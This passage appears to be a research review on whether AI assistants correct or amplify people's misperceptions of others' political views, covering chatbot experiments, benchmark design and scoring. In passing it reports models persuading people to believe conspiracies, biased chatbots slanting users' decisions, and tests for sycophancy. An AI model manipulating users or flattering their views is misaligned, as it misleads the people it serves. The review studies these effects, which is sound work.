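The uneven group sizes are a possible weakness. Of the 753 Democrats recruited, some were excluded for reasons such as repeatedly switching browser tabs, which left 198 in the Republican chatbot group and about 240 in each of the others. If the groups started out equal, the Republican chatbot group lost about a fifth of its members and the others lost very few. The people excluded from that group may have been the ones who liked the chatbot least. But the effect was still 9.75 points in a later experiment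 with 1,104 Democrats that adjusted for warmth measured beforehand, so the exclusions probably don't explain most of the result.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on these feelings. After talking to a chatbot for five minutes, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose whether to spend three minutes talking to a real supporter of the other party or writing about their own death, and they had to do what they chose. Of those who had talked about immigration with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The effect was clear among Republicans but too small to be sure of among Democrats, though the difference between the parties could be due to chance.

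The chatbot was more likeable in this study and the one with 1,104 Democrats. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5.2-mini, and told it to be warm, to admit where its own side gets things wrong and to bring up shared values when they arose naturally. They told the control chatbot to look for points to argue about. Another model rated the transcripts and scored the party chatbot as friendlier and more empathetic than the control. In the Space Invaders experiment, which used plainer instructions, it had scored the two as about equally friendly, so friendliness can't explain all of the results. But people who warmed to the party chatbot may have been responding to an unusually pleasant and self-critical opponent.

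One advantage of a chatbot is that people may be more willing to talk to it. In another study, 608 participants repeatedly chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and varying amounts of time contemplating their own death. On average, they treated the conversation as equivalent to 9.65 minutes of contemplation if the partner was a human opponent, and 5.06 minutes if it was an AI. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant had little preference between the two. Most of the difference in the averages comes from a minority who strongly wanted to avoid a human opponent.

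### An opponent who agrees on cue

A chatbot can change what people believe about the other party whether or not it portrays that party accurately. The clearest evidence comes from *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned the chatbot's party and its opinion.

In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position on it. A model summarized the position in a statement that the participant could edit. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with the statement and, as a measure of their beliefs about others, how much they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. They next had a conversation of up to four exchanges with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or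 the other party, and it either shared or opposed the participant's position. Afterwards, participants repeated the ratings.

Kim and colleagues compared each group with participants who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, since people mostly discuss politics with allies. An agreeing chatbot from the other party had by far the largest effect. It reduced the perceived distance between the participant's own position and the other party's by 11.3 points. The perceived distance between the two parties fell by 9.6 points, or 19% of its starting level. These participants also felt about 4 points warmer towards the other party. Their own positions hardly changed.

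The researchers did not check whether these perceptions became more accurate. Participants wrote their own statements, so probably no survey has asked the public about exactly the same ones. The researchers assigned whether the chatbot agreed with the participant, so a Democrat could talk to a Republican chatbot that shared her view of tariffs even if hardly any real Republicans did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she agrees completely with her own statement (100) and thinks Republicans would rate it 30. After talking to the agreeing chatbot, she raises that estimate to 41. If Republicans would rate the statement 50 in a survey, her error has fallen from 20 points to 9. If they would rate it 25, her error has grown from 5 points to 16. In both cases, the experiment records an 11-point fall in perceived distance and counts it as less polarization.

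Participants rated the chatbots that defied expectations as less accurate representatives of their party, but still changed their view of the party. About a quarter of participants misjudged the chatbot's stance on the issue, and the effects were larger among those who identified it correctly.

Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them also changed participants' perceptions, making them think their position was 5.4 points further from their party's than they otherwise would have. This could be a useful correction, because Dias and colleagues found that partisans underestimated the disagreement within their own party. But its accuracy also depended on the opinion the researchers had assigned to the chatbot.

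People most enjoyed the chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, and they were most willing to have similar discussions again after talking to it. If a company let users choose a persona, users might therefore avoid the ones that would surprise them.

### What lasts

The effect on warmth mostly faded within a week. When 924 of the 1,104 Democrats in Lira Luttges and colleagues' follow-up study returned a week later, the effect had shrunk from 9.75 points to about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. Many ratings were bunched near zero, so the researchers also analysed people's rank order, and by that measure about a fifth of the effect remained. The remaining effect seemed to be concentrated among the strongest partisans, but the evidence for that is uncertain. The survey a week later asked only about warmth, so nobody knows whether corrected beliefs about the other party's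 environmental views would have lasted longer.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again at least four weeks later and found that only one effect, on a belief about others, remained. People who had met a member of their own party who disagreed with them still saw themselves as 3.9 points further from that party, compared with 5.4 at first. This effect may have outlasted the others because the news regularly reminds people what the other party is supposed to be like but seldom reports on quiet disagreement within their own.

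Some effects on political attitudes last longer. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that some of its 5,198 participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued in favour of immigration, and that the effect on their own attitudes was still present five weeks later. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2022), in *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes*, an early report on the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, found that six of the ten treatments they retested still reduced dislike of the other party after about two weeks. None of those treatments involved a modern chatbot.

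Short conversations may not be enough to change beliefs for long. Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that a chatbot is always available and could repeat the lesson. Repeating other treatments for political hostility has not helped much, but nobody seems to have tried repetition with beliefs about what others think.

### Facts, networks and accusations of bias

There is far more research on whether AI can correct beliefs about facts than on whether it can correct beliefs about what other people think. Two of the experiments on factual beliefs address situations where people also hear from each other or may suspect the AI of taking sides, which matter for beliefs about others too.

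Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, studied 1,265 people in the last three months of 2024. Participants rated how far they believed political statements on subjects such as inflation and immigration, each of which was objectively true or false. They then saw other people's answers and could change their own. The control group saw three answers from other participants. The rest saw two, plus a message from an AI that adapted its style and sources to the reader. People who saw the AI's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. (One of the paper's tables has these figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

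The researchers had told the model whether each statement was true, so the experiment shows that people will accept accurate information from an AI, but not that an AI would provide it without that help.

Participants also chose whom to follow in the next round. About 70% of those who saw the AI followed it at least once. Excluding the AI, the people this group followed had more accurate beliefs than the people the control group followed, by about half a point on a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4. Proma and colleagues see this as a benefit, and for factual beliefs it is. But someone who mostly follows well-informed people may come to overestimate how well informed everyone else is. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure what participants thought the public believed.

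An AI is less persuasive when people distrust it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) also studied beliefs about facts. Its participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their minds while remaining truthful. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

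Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. Participants who had read the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing harder.

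An assistant that described the other party favourably might meet even more resistance, because a suspicious user could take the description as proof of bias. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning left nearly three-quarters of the effect intact, whereas in Druckman's experiment with survey figures, a paragraph about unreliable polls cancelled almost all of the effect on people's attitudes. The comparison is loose, since the first experiment measured factual beliefs and Druckman's measured support for violence and undemocratic practices. Still, unlike a printed figure, an AI can respond to a user's objections.

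Persuasion helps only if the information is right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that a model can raise belief in a false theory as well as lower it. A model's bias can also influence users who didn't ask for it. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with the help of different versions of ChatGPT, and members of both parties leaned towards the slant of whichever biased version they used. These studies concern beliefs about facts and people's own decisions, but Dias and colleagues found that people also accept false statistics about the other party, so there is little reason to expect beliefs about others to be less vulnerable.

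People's beliefs sometimes move away from what an AI tells them, as happened in 19.3% of trials in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025). Some participants also misread which side the AI was on, more often if they had started out less sure of their view. This matters for beliefs about public opinion, which many people hold only weakly, although a percentage is harder to misread than a paragraph of argument.

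### Asking an ordinary assistant

The studies by Lira Luttges et al. and Kim et al. both used chatbots that played the role of partisans. People who want to know what Republicans think can ask an assistant to play one, but they can also ask it directly. The assistant may then give a figure, cite a poll or describe the range of opinion. No published trial appears to have compared users' guesses about others' views with survey results before and after such an answer.

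Some experiments come close to testing whether AI assistants change people's perceptions of what others believe. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants discussed policy proposals with widely used models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a control group chatted about travel. This is much closer to everyday use than talking to a chatbot with a party label, but the experiment measured participants' own views of the proposals. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) compared a chatbot equipped with climate knowledge with an ordinary web search and other alternatives. Its 1,201 participants were already concerned about the climate, and the misperceptions were about which actions reduce emissions most. The study did not measure how many other people they thought were willing to take those actions.

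Conlon and Schwardmann asked people who had talked to an ordinary chatbot to guess what others had chosen. But the conversations were about the user's own decision, and any information about other people came up only by chance.

Measures of empathy are not a good substitute for testing whether people know what others believe. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue for or against their own position, most of them with an AI and 58 of them alone in an essay. When people defended their own position and the AI argued the other side, they reported understanding the other side's perspective better than people who defended theirs in an essay. When people argued against their own position, those who used the AI reported less understanding than those who wrote an essay. The study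 did not test whether participants could say what the other side thinks, and people can feel they understand their opponents while still misjudging their views.

Researchers have begun to test which parts of an AI conversation change people's beliefs in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares an AI that tries to persuade with one told only to inform. It also compares a full dialogue with a single tailored message. The same comparisons for misperceptions of public opinion would show whether correcting them takes a conversation or just one accurate sentence.

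## How can correction and amplification be measured?

A full test has two stages. First, a researcher asks the assistant what people think, then compares its answers with surveys and with people's own guesses. Second, the researcher runs a randomised trial in which some users talk to the assistant and others do something else, then checks whose guesses moved closer to the survey figures. The first stage is inexpensive and can cover thousands of answers, but it doesn't measure what users believe afterwards. The trial does, but only for a handful of questions. Nobody appears to have published a test that combines the two, though most of the parts already exist.

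### The closest existing benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. The one closest to measuring correction and amplification comes from *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). It compares models' and paid crowd workers' estimates of how groups such as Democrats and women had answered the same survey questions. Crowd workers' estimates put 25.0% of people under the wrong answer, compared with 20.4% for GPT-4. The benchmark has only four human estimates per question, too few to show how widely guesses vary, and it doesn't test how talking to a model affects people.

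Nguyen and colleagues also asked 2,046 people both whether they agreed with everyday statements and whether most others would. For example, 89% agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and all of them expected most others to agree. But participants never estimated how many others would agree, so the data can't show how far off their expectations were.

Powdthavee and Geiger's climate data come closer, because they include both actual and perceived support as percentages. Besides the 125 countries, the researchers tested the models on 24 American climate policies, using three nationally representative surveys. Llama's predictions of perceived support were off by 3.7 points on average, Claude's by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's by 17.0. But the researchers did not ask the models to estimate actual support, which is what most users would want to know.

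Some benchmarks that sound relevant don't directly test whether AI assistants correct or amplify people's misperceptions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recreates a classic study, in which Princeton students thought others were more comfortable with campus drinking than they themselves were, to test whether simulated students make the same mistake. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) measures how often AI agents hide a dissenting opinion from other agents.

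### Choosing the questions

Each question needs one figure for what people think and another for what they believe others think. Both should come from probability surveys, which select people at random from the whole population. Lira Luttges and colleagues got both from the same 500 online participants. This is cheap and keeps the wording identical, but such a sample may not represent the public.

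The set should also include questions on which people guess too low, too high and about right. If every question were about climate action, where people underestimate others' support, an assistant that exaggerated everyone's goodwill would seem to correct misperceptions. Where people's guesses are already about right, an assistant has little to correct and can easily make those guesses worse.

### Asking as users would

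Survey questions are a poor guide to what people type into a chatbot. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, requests for information, help with writing or help with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. A test should therefore include both direct questions ("Do most people want wind farms?") and tasks in which a claim about public opinion may appear incidentally, such as writing a speech to a local council.

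A test should include loaded questions, such as "Why do so few people want to pay for climate action?" *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) gave three models questions containing false assumptions about political parties' positions. The models did not reliably reject these assumptions, even when they could give the right answer.

The researcher then varies the conditions one at a time:

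- **Search.** With search off, the answers reflect what the model has learned. With search on, they are closer to what most users get.
- **Language.** The share of Americans who support a policy is the same whether the user asks in English or Spanish. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong.
- **The user's own view.** The user says they are in favour, says they are against, or says nothing, which tests for sycophancy.

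Each question needs to be repeated in new conversations, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, because the same wording can produce different answers. Asking 30 questions in four phrasings, three languages and three versions of the user's view, with search on and off, would produce 21,600 answers if each combination were run ten times.

Researchers should score what the user would see rather than the model's internal probabilities. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a simulated biased coin should land heads. The probability it gave to writing "heads" was badly off, but the percentages it stated were much closer. The method matters for opinions too. Across the whole benchmark, where lower scores are better, GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.550 when the researchers used its internal probabilities. Giving every answer the same percentage would have scored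 0.363, so GPT-4 did better than this uninformed guess by the first method and worse by the second.

Liu and colleagues found that the percentages a model states for a group often don't match the answer it chooses when it speaks as a member of that group. A test of personas therefore needs its own score, based on how often the persona gives each answer.

### Scoring an answer with a figure

The signed error is a − t, where a is the assistant's figure and t is the survey figure. It is negative when the assistant's figure is too low. The mean absolute error is the average of |a − t|. For questions that compare two groups, the researcher also calculates the exaggeration ratio.

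Models rarely give a single clear number. Parikh and colleagues wrote a program to find the percentages in models' answers, took the midpoint when a model gave a range, and rescaled figures that didn't add up to 100%. They also had to match the models' categories to those of the polls, which include people who haven't heard enough to have an opinion. If 60% support a policy, 20% oppose it and 20% are unsure, then "60%" and "75% of those with an opinion" are both correct. Researchers should settle the rules for handling such differences before seeing any answers.

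Researchers can tell whether an assistant corrects or amplifies misperceptions only by comparing these scores with people's guesses. The most useful comparison is the share of people whose guess was further from the survey figure than the assistant's answer, since those are the people the assistant could help.

### Scoring an answer without one

Researchers also have to convert statements such as "Many people support wind farms" into numbers, and readers disagree about which number such a statement means. In *Most quantifiers have many meanings*, Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024) had 71 people judge whether sentences containing words such as "most", "many" and "few" were true of particular percentages. The sentences used nonsense words ("Most of the gleerbs are fizzda") so that knowledge of the subject would not affect the answers. Participants still fell into four groups that attached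 the words to different percentages.

On real subjects, the meaning of a word such as "many" also depends on context. "Many of the students failed" may be true if 20% failed, but 20% would seem a strange reading of "many voters support the president". A fixed table that converts words into percentages would miss this, so it would be a rough substitute at best. Such a table could use the percentages that 25 people gave for words such as "few", "some" and "most" in *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023).

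A sounder method is to show each answer to a panel of perhaps 20 people, ask what percentage it implies, and use the median reply as the assistant's figure. Asking panel members what they now believe would mix the assistant's answer with their own earlier opinions. The spread of replies is worth reporting too, because an answer that half the panel reads as 30% and half as 60% will mislead some readers whatever the true figure is.

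Having another AI model read the answers would be cheaper, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach different numbers to words for probability than people do, though they put the words in much the same order. Asking a model to explain its choice made its numbers more stable but not necessarily closer to people's. A researcher could let a model score thousands of answers if a panel scores a few hundred of the same ones as a check.

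### An example with three questions

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant five times about each of three figures. The numbers in the table are invented, and the people guessing are a sample of all adults.

| | Adults who would accept a wind farm nearby | Democrats who want stricter rules for landlords | Republicans who want stricter rules for landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey figure (%) | 70 | 80 | 40 |
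| People's average guess (%) | 50 | 85 | 25 |
| The assistant's answers | 58%; 62%; 56%; "55 to 65%"; "a clear majority" | 88%; 90%; 88%; "85 to 95%"; "nearly all" | 28%; 30%; "about a third"; "a minority"; no answer |
| The same answers as numbers | 58, 62, 56, 60, 64 | 88, 90, 88, 90, 94 | 28, 30, 33, 29 |
| Assistant's average (%) | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Assistant's signed error | −10 | +10 | −10 |
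| Signed error of people's average guess | −20 | +5 | −15 |
| People more than 10 points off | 76% | 38% | 68% |
| Verdict, if people believe the average answer | corrects most people | amplifies for most people | corrects most people |

"55 to 65%" is scored as 60 under the midpoint rule, and "a clear majority" is scored as 64, the panel's median. The assistant is more accurate overall, with a mean absolute error of 10 points compared with 13.3 for people's average guesses. But for Democrats, 62% of people were already closer to the truth than the assistant, so believing it would make them less accurate.

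The difference between the parties is 40 points in the survey and 60 points in both people's guesses and the assistant's answers. The exaggeration ratio is therefore 1.5 for both. This assistant would give people a better idea of how many Republicans want stricter rules, but would leave them thinking the parties are as far apart as before.

### A trial with four groups

The verdicts in the table assume that users believe what they read. To find out what they actually come to believe, the researcher assigns people at random to one of four groups:

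- One group asks the assistant about public opinion.
- One reads the survey figure in a single sentence.
- One searches the web.
- One talks to the assistant about something unrelated, such as travel.

The unrelated chat shows how much guesses change just from answering the same question twice. Comparing the assistant with web search shows what people gain or lose by switching from one to the other. Comparing the assistant with the group that reads only the figure shows whether a conversation adds anything to a single accurate sentence.

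Similar trials already exist for factual knowledge. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, and tested what they learned about crime rates and vaccine safety. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Each participant researched two of four topics, and the other two showed how much beliefs changed without research. Both methods made people's beliefs more accurate by nearly the same amount, and the chatbot users finished slightly faster.

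Luettgau and colleagues warn that most search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a group that searches the web may also be reading AI answers. A researcher could hide the summaries to compare the assistant with ordinary search, or leave them in to compare it with the search people actually use. Both versions would be worth running if there is money for a fifth group.

Participants guess what others believe before the conversation, immediately afterwards and a month later. Asking how sure they are would also show whether the conversation has made someone more confident in a wrong figure. Kim and colleagues provide a good model for the last survey. They presented their follow-up as an unrelated study so that participants would be less likely to repeat what they thought the researchers wanted. After at least four weeks, 82% returned, and the researchers found no evidence that dropout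 rates differed between groups.

The delay also helps with what Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, call numerical anchoring. Someone who has just read "69%" may write down a number near it without having changed their mind. This could make correction seem more effective than it is, especially when the figure is given on its own. Asking the question in another form, such as how many of 20 neighbours would agree, makes copying harder.

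A trial of this kind measures the effect of access to the assistant, not the effect of anything specific it writes. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a researcher who assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll makes it worse, so their conversations differ for reasons that may also affect their opinions. Similarly, users who press an assistant for a figure may be more curious or better informed than those who don't, so if they end up more accurate, the figure may not be the reason. To test whether figures help, the researcher has to choose at random which users get one.

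### When the average improves but some people get worse

For each user, the change in error is |v − t| − |u − t|, where u is the guess before and v is the guess after. A negative number means correction. The average change in each group can hide harm to people who started out nearly right. The table gives invented results for two of the four groups, with average errors in percentage points.

| How far off people were at first | Share of people | Error before | Error after unrelated chat | Error after asking the assistant | Effect of the assistant |
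|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 30% | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 worse |
| More than 5 points | 70% | 26 | 23 | 13 | 10 better |
| Everyone | 100% | 19.1 | 18.2 | 12.1 | 6.1 better |

The assistant reduces the average error by a third, but the 30% of people who started closest to the truth become less accurate on average.

The unrelated chat also helps researchers account for luck in people's first guesses. People who were close at first go from 3 points off to 7 even when they only talk about travel, because some of them had guessed well by luck and are less lucky the second time. People whose first guess was unusually bad tend to improve for the same reason. Without the unrelated chat for comparison, a researcher would attribute a 7-point decline in accuracy entirely to the assistant, when it caused only 3 points of the decline. This matters a great deal for beliefs about others, since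 partisans' estimates often move by 16 points or more from one survey to the next.

Harm of this size is also easy to miss. If errors have a standard deviation of 10 points both among people who started near the truth and among those who didn't, about 55 people per group would usually be enough to detect the overall improvement. Detecting the harm to those who started close would take about 580 per group, or roughly 2,300 people in total. If 82% return after a month, the researcher would need to recruit about 2,800 people to have that many left. A researcher running a small trial could therefore find a clear overall improvement but have almost no chance of detecting the harm to people who started close.

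### What DeliberationBench measures instead

*DeliberationBench*, from March 2026, is the best example so far of judging an AI's influence on users against an outside standard, in this case the deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then give their views again. The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave.

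In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again. A quarter of them talked about travel instead of the proposals. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations about them, but not after the travel chats. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a 0-to-10 scale, which the AI conversations did not do.

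All of this is about people's own views. There is no correct level of support for a carbon tax, so the benchmark measures whether an AI moves people in the direction that careful discussion would. Someone could move in that direction and still believe that hardly anyone agrees with them.

Researchers could easily adapt the experiment by also asking participants to guess, before and after the conversation, what percentage of Americans support each proposal. They could compare the guesses with results from the polls' opening surveys, although some are now seven years old. The benchmark leaves out immigration because too much had changed since the poll on it, and measuring beliefs about what others think would require an even more recent survey.

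### What could distort the results

**Survey error.** Polls are less reliable than a single percentage suggests. Parikh and colleagues note that the response rate to American telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018. But a moderate error often doesn't change whether the assistant or the public is closer to the truth, because the researcher compares both with the same figure. In the wind farm example, the assistant's 60% is closer than the average guess of 50% as long as the truth is above 55%. A random survey of 1,000 people that finds 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance alone won't reverse the result.

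The exaggeration ratio is much more sensitive to sampling error. If the survey included 350 people from each party, the real difference, estimated at 40 points, could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 47. The ratio, estimated at 1.5, could then be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.8.

People may support "climate action" but not "paying 1% of household income every month". If a user's question is less specific than the survey's, the assistant may give a correct answer to a different question. Asking the assistant the survey's exact question as well as looser versions shows how much of the error comes from the difference in wording.

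**Old polls.** An assistant with search may find a newer poll than the researcher's and lose marks for using it. The best remedy is to run the opinion survey in the same weeks as the test. Otherwise, the researcher can record which poll each answer relied on and when that poll took place.

A model may do well on a famous survey only because its training text included the results. An assistant with web search could also find the benchmark once it is online. To test for this, a researcher can commission some new survey questions and keep the results private until the test is over. If the assistant is much less accurate on those, its other scores overstate how well it would do on questions nobody has polled.

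**Refusals.** Gemini gave no predictions for any of Powdthavee and Geiger's 24 climate policies. Leaving refusals out makes a cautious assistant look accurate, because it is scored only on the few questions it answers. But refusals shouldn't be counted as errors, because a refusal probably leaves the user's guess unchanged. The simplest solution is to report how often the assistant refuses and, in the trial, to include the users it refused to answer when calculating the results.

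**Changes to the model.** Developers can replace the model behind an assistant halfway through a study, so that people who take part in different weeks use different products. Recruiting for all four groups on the same days keeps the comparison between them fair. Asking the assistant a fixed set of questions every day would reveal a change. Researchers can also put these questions to a new model that comes out after the trial. If its answers are close to the old model's, the trial's results probably still apply, but if they are very different, the researchers will need to run the trial again.

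## What should an assistant say when asked what others think?

An assistant should usually give a survey figure, with its date and the question people answered, and mention how much members of the group disagree. No experiment seems to have compared this with other possible answers, so the case for it rests partly on reasoning. It is harder to say what an assistant should do when a user is wrong about what others think but hasn't asked.

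### What developers have published

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The October 2026 version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

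None of the five values is about public opinion, though honesty clearly rules out inventing a percentage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Model Spec much like the old one. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Describing a divided group is a difficult case, because an assistant can be honest and still choose a misleading figure.

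The equivalent document for Claude is a constitution, which Anthropic calls the final authority on its vision for the model, while warning that Claude may not always live up to it. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that come with every conversation, told it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". A model passes if people who hold a view would accept its explanation of that view as their own. This is a good standard for describing a view, but it doesn't cover how many people hold it. A user who reads an excellent case against regulating carbon dioxide may assume that most Republicans agree with it.

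Anthropic's test of political even-handedness has the same limitation. It compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts from opposing sides, so a model that exaggerated both parties' views by the same amount could still get a high score. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude marked a pair down if both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments or better evidence.

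### Do most Republicans oppose action on climate change?

When an assistant is asked whether Republicans support action on climate change, the answer depends on the action. In a March 2026 Pew survey of 3,524 adults, 31% of Republicans and independents who lean Republican said the federal government was doing too little to reduce the effects of climate change, but 54% supported the United States taking part in international efforts to reduce them (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*).

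Not all of the other 69% opposed action, because people could also say that the government was doing "about the right amount". In the full results from the Pew Research Center (2026), 15% of all adults said it was doing too much. Republicans and those who lean Republican made up about 46% of the public, so at most about a third of them could have said "too much". But by then the Trump administration had withdrawn from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions, so someone who answered "about the right amount" could reasonably count as an opponent.

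Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change in the American Mind*, surveyed 930 registered voters in April and separated Republicans by ideology.

| Statement or policy | Liberal and moderate Republicans who agree (%) | Conservative Republicans who agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund farmers to store more carbon in soil | 85 | 85 |
| Regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant | 73 | 56 |
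| Move the economy to 100% clean energy by 2050 | 55 | 31 |
| Global warming should be a high or very high government priority | 36 | 11 |

Nobody appears to have measured how Americans think Republicans would answer these questions. Many users probably overestimate the opposition, as the Democrats in a study by Lira Luttges and colleagues did with green consumer habits.

### Four possible answers

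The assistant could describe a typical member: "Republicans tend to distrust climate policy and worry more about energy prices." This might help a user who doesn't realize that the parties disagree (87% of Democrats say the government is doing too little), but it makes Republicans sound more alike than they are. In the Pew survey, 48% of Republicans under 30 said the government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 or over. Partisans already underestimate this kind of variety, and the description would probably reinforce that mistake.

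An assistant would avoid that problem by giving a balanced list of views, such as "Some Republicans oppose climate policies because of the cost, while others support clean energy or international agreements." This could correct the belief that all Republicans oppose action. However, a user who thinks 90% of Republicans oppose action could agree with the whole list and keep that estimate. The list could also suggest an even split where there isn't one. For example, 85% of Republicans support paying farmers to store carbon.

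A survey figure gives the user something definite to compare with their own guess, but a single figure can mislead. A user who hears only about the 31% may conclude that the other 69% oppose action. One who hears only about the 54% may expect Republicans to support most climate policies. An answer with both is still short:

> Republican support for climate action depends on the action. In a Pew survey in March 2026, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents supported US participation in international efforts to reduce the effects of climate change, but 31% said the federal government was doing too little. Younger Republicans were more likely to say so, at 48% of those under 30.

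Citing survey figures is better supported by evidence than the other kinds of answer, because experiments have shown that people's beliefs about what others think become more accurate when they see such figures. But researchers provided the figures in those experiments. An assistant's figure may be wrong, or people may trust it less.

The assistant could also refuse to answer. This does no harm if the user's guess was already accurate, but if the user thinks 90% of Republicans oppose all action, a refusal misses an easy chance to correct them, and some users may take it as a sign that the truth is embarrassing. When an assistant can't find a survey, it would do better to say so than to refuse or make up a number.

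These comparisons are based on reasoning, apart from the survey findings and experiments mentioned. A simple way to check them would be to run a trial that gives each answer to a different group of users.

### Making the figures more reliable

An assistant that searches for polls before it answers can give a recent figure and its source. The evidence that searching helps is weak, since it did not make models consistently more accurate about Harris in 2024. An assistant can also misread a genuine poll. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2026 Volume I Toplines* (2026) shows that 55% of Republicans are very or somewhat concerned about climate change. An assistant could cite that figure as proof that most Republicans want action, but it measures concern, not support for any policy. ecoAmerica is also a climate advocacy group, and it used an online panel. The user needs to know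 who ran the survey and what it asked.

Research on partisans' misperceptions is a good reason for an assistant to describe the spread of opinion within a group, but nobody seems to have tested whether such descriptions correct those misperceptions. Figures for smaller groups are also less reliable. Leiserowitz and colleagues interviewed only 123 liberal and moderate Republicans, which gives a margin of error of 9 points. The 17-point difference over carbon dioxide is large enough to be real, but an assistant that divided those 123 people further by age or region would mostly be reporting chance variation.

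**Stating uncertainty.** The margin of error for all Republicans in that survey is 5 points, but in the Pew survey, asking about a different kind of action moved the figure by 23 points. An assistant that added only "plus or minus 5 points" would make the answer seem more exact than it is. A general warning that polls can be wrong may do more harm than good, because in Druckman's experiment a paragraph with such a warning cancelled nearly all of a correction's effect on attitudes. It is more useful to state the specific problem, such as an old survey or a question that doesn't quite match the user's.

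**Fine-tuning on surveys.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four freely downloadable models on 3,229 Pew questions, together with the answers of 22 groups such as Republicans, Hindus and people with low incomes. The models learned to match the whole spread of answers, not just the most common one. For each question, the training reduced

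D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the share of the group that gave an answer and q is the probability the model assigned to it. The penalty is heavy when the model treats a common answer as unlikely. If a group splits 54 to 46, for example, a model that predicts 94 to 6 has a penalty of 0.64, and one that predicts 70 to 30 has a penalty of only 0.06.

Suh and colleagues then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other surveys and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The table shows how far the largest model's predictions were from the real answers, so lower numbers are better.

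| Source of the prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| The same percentage for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
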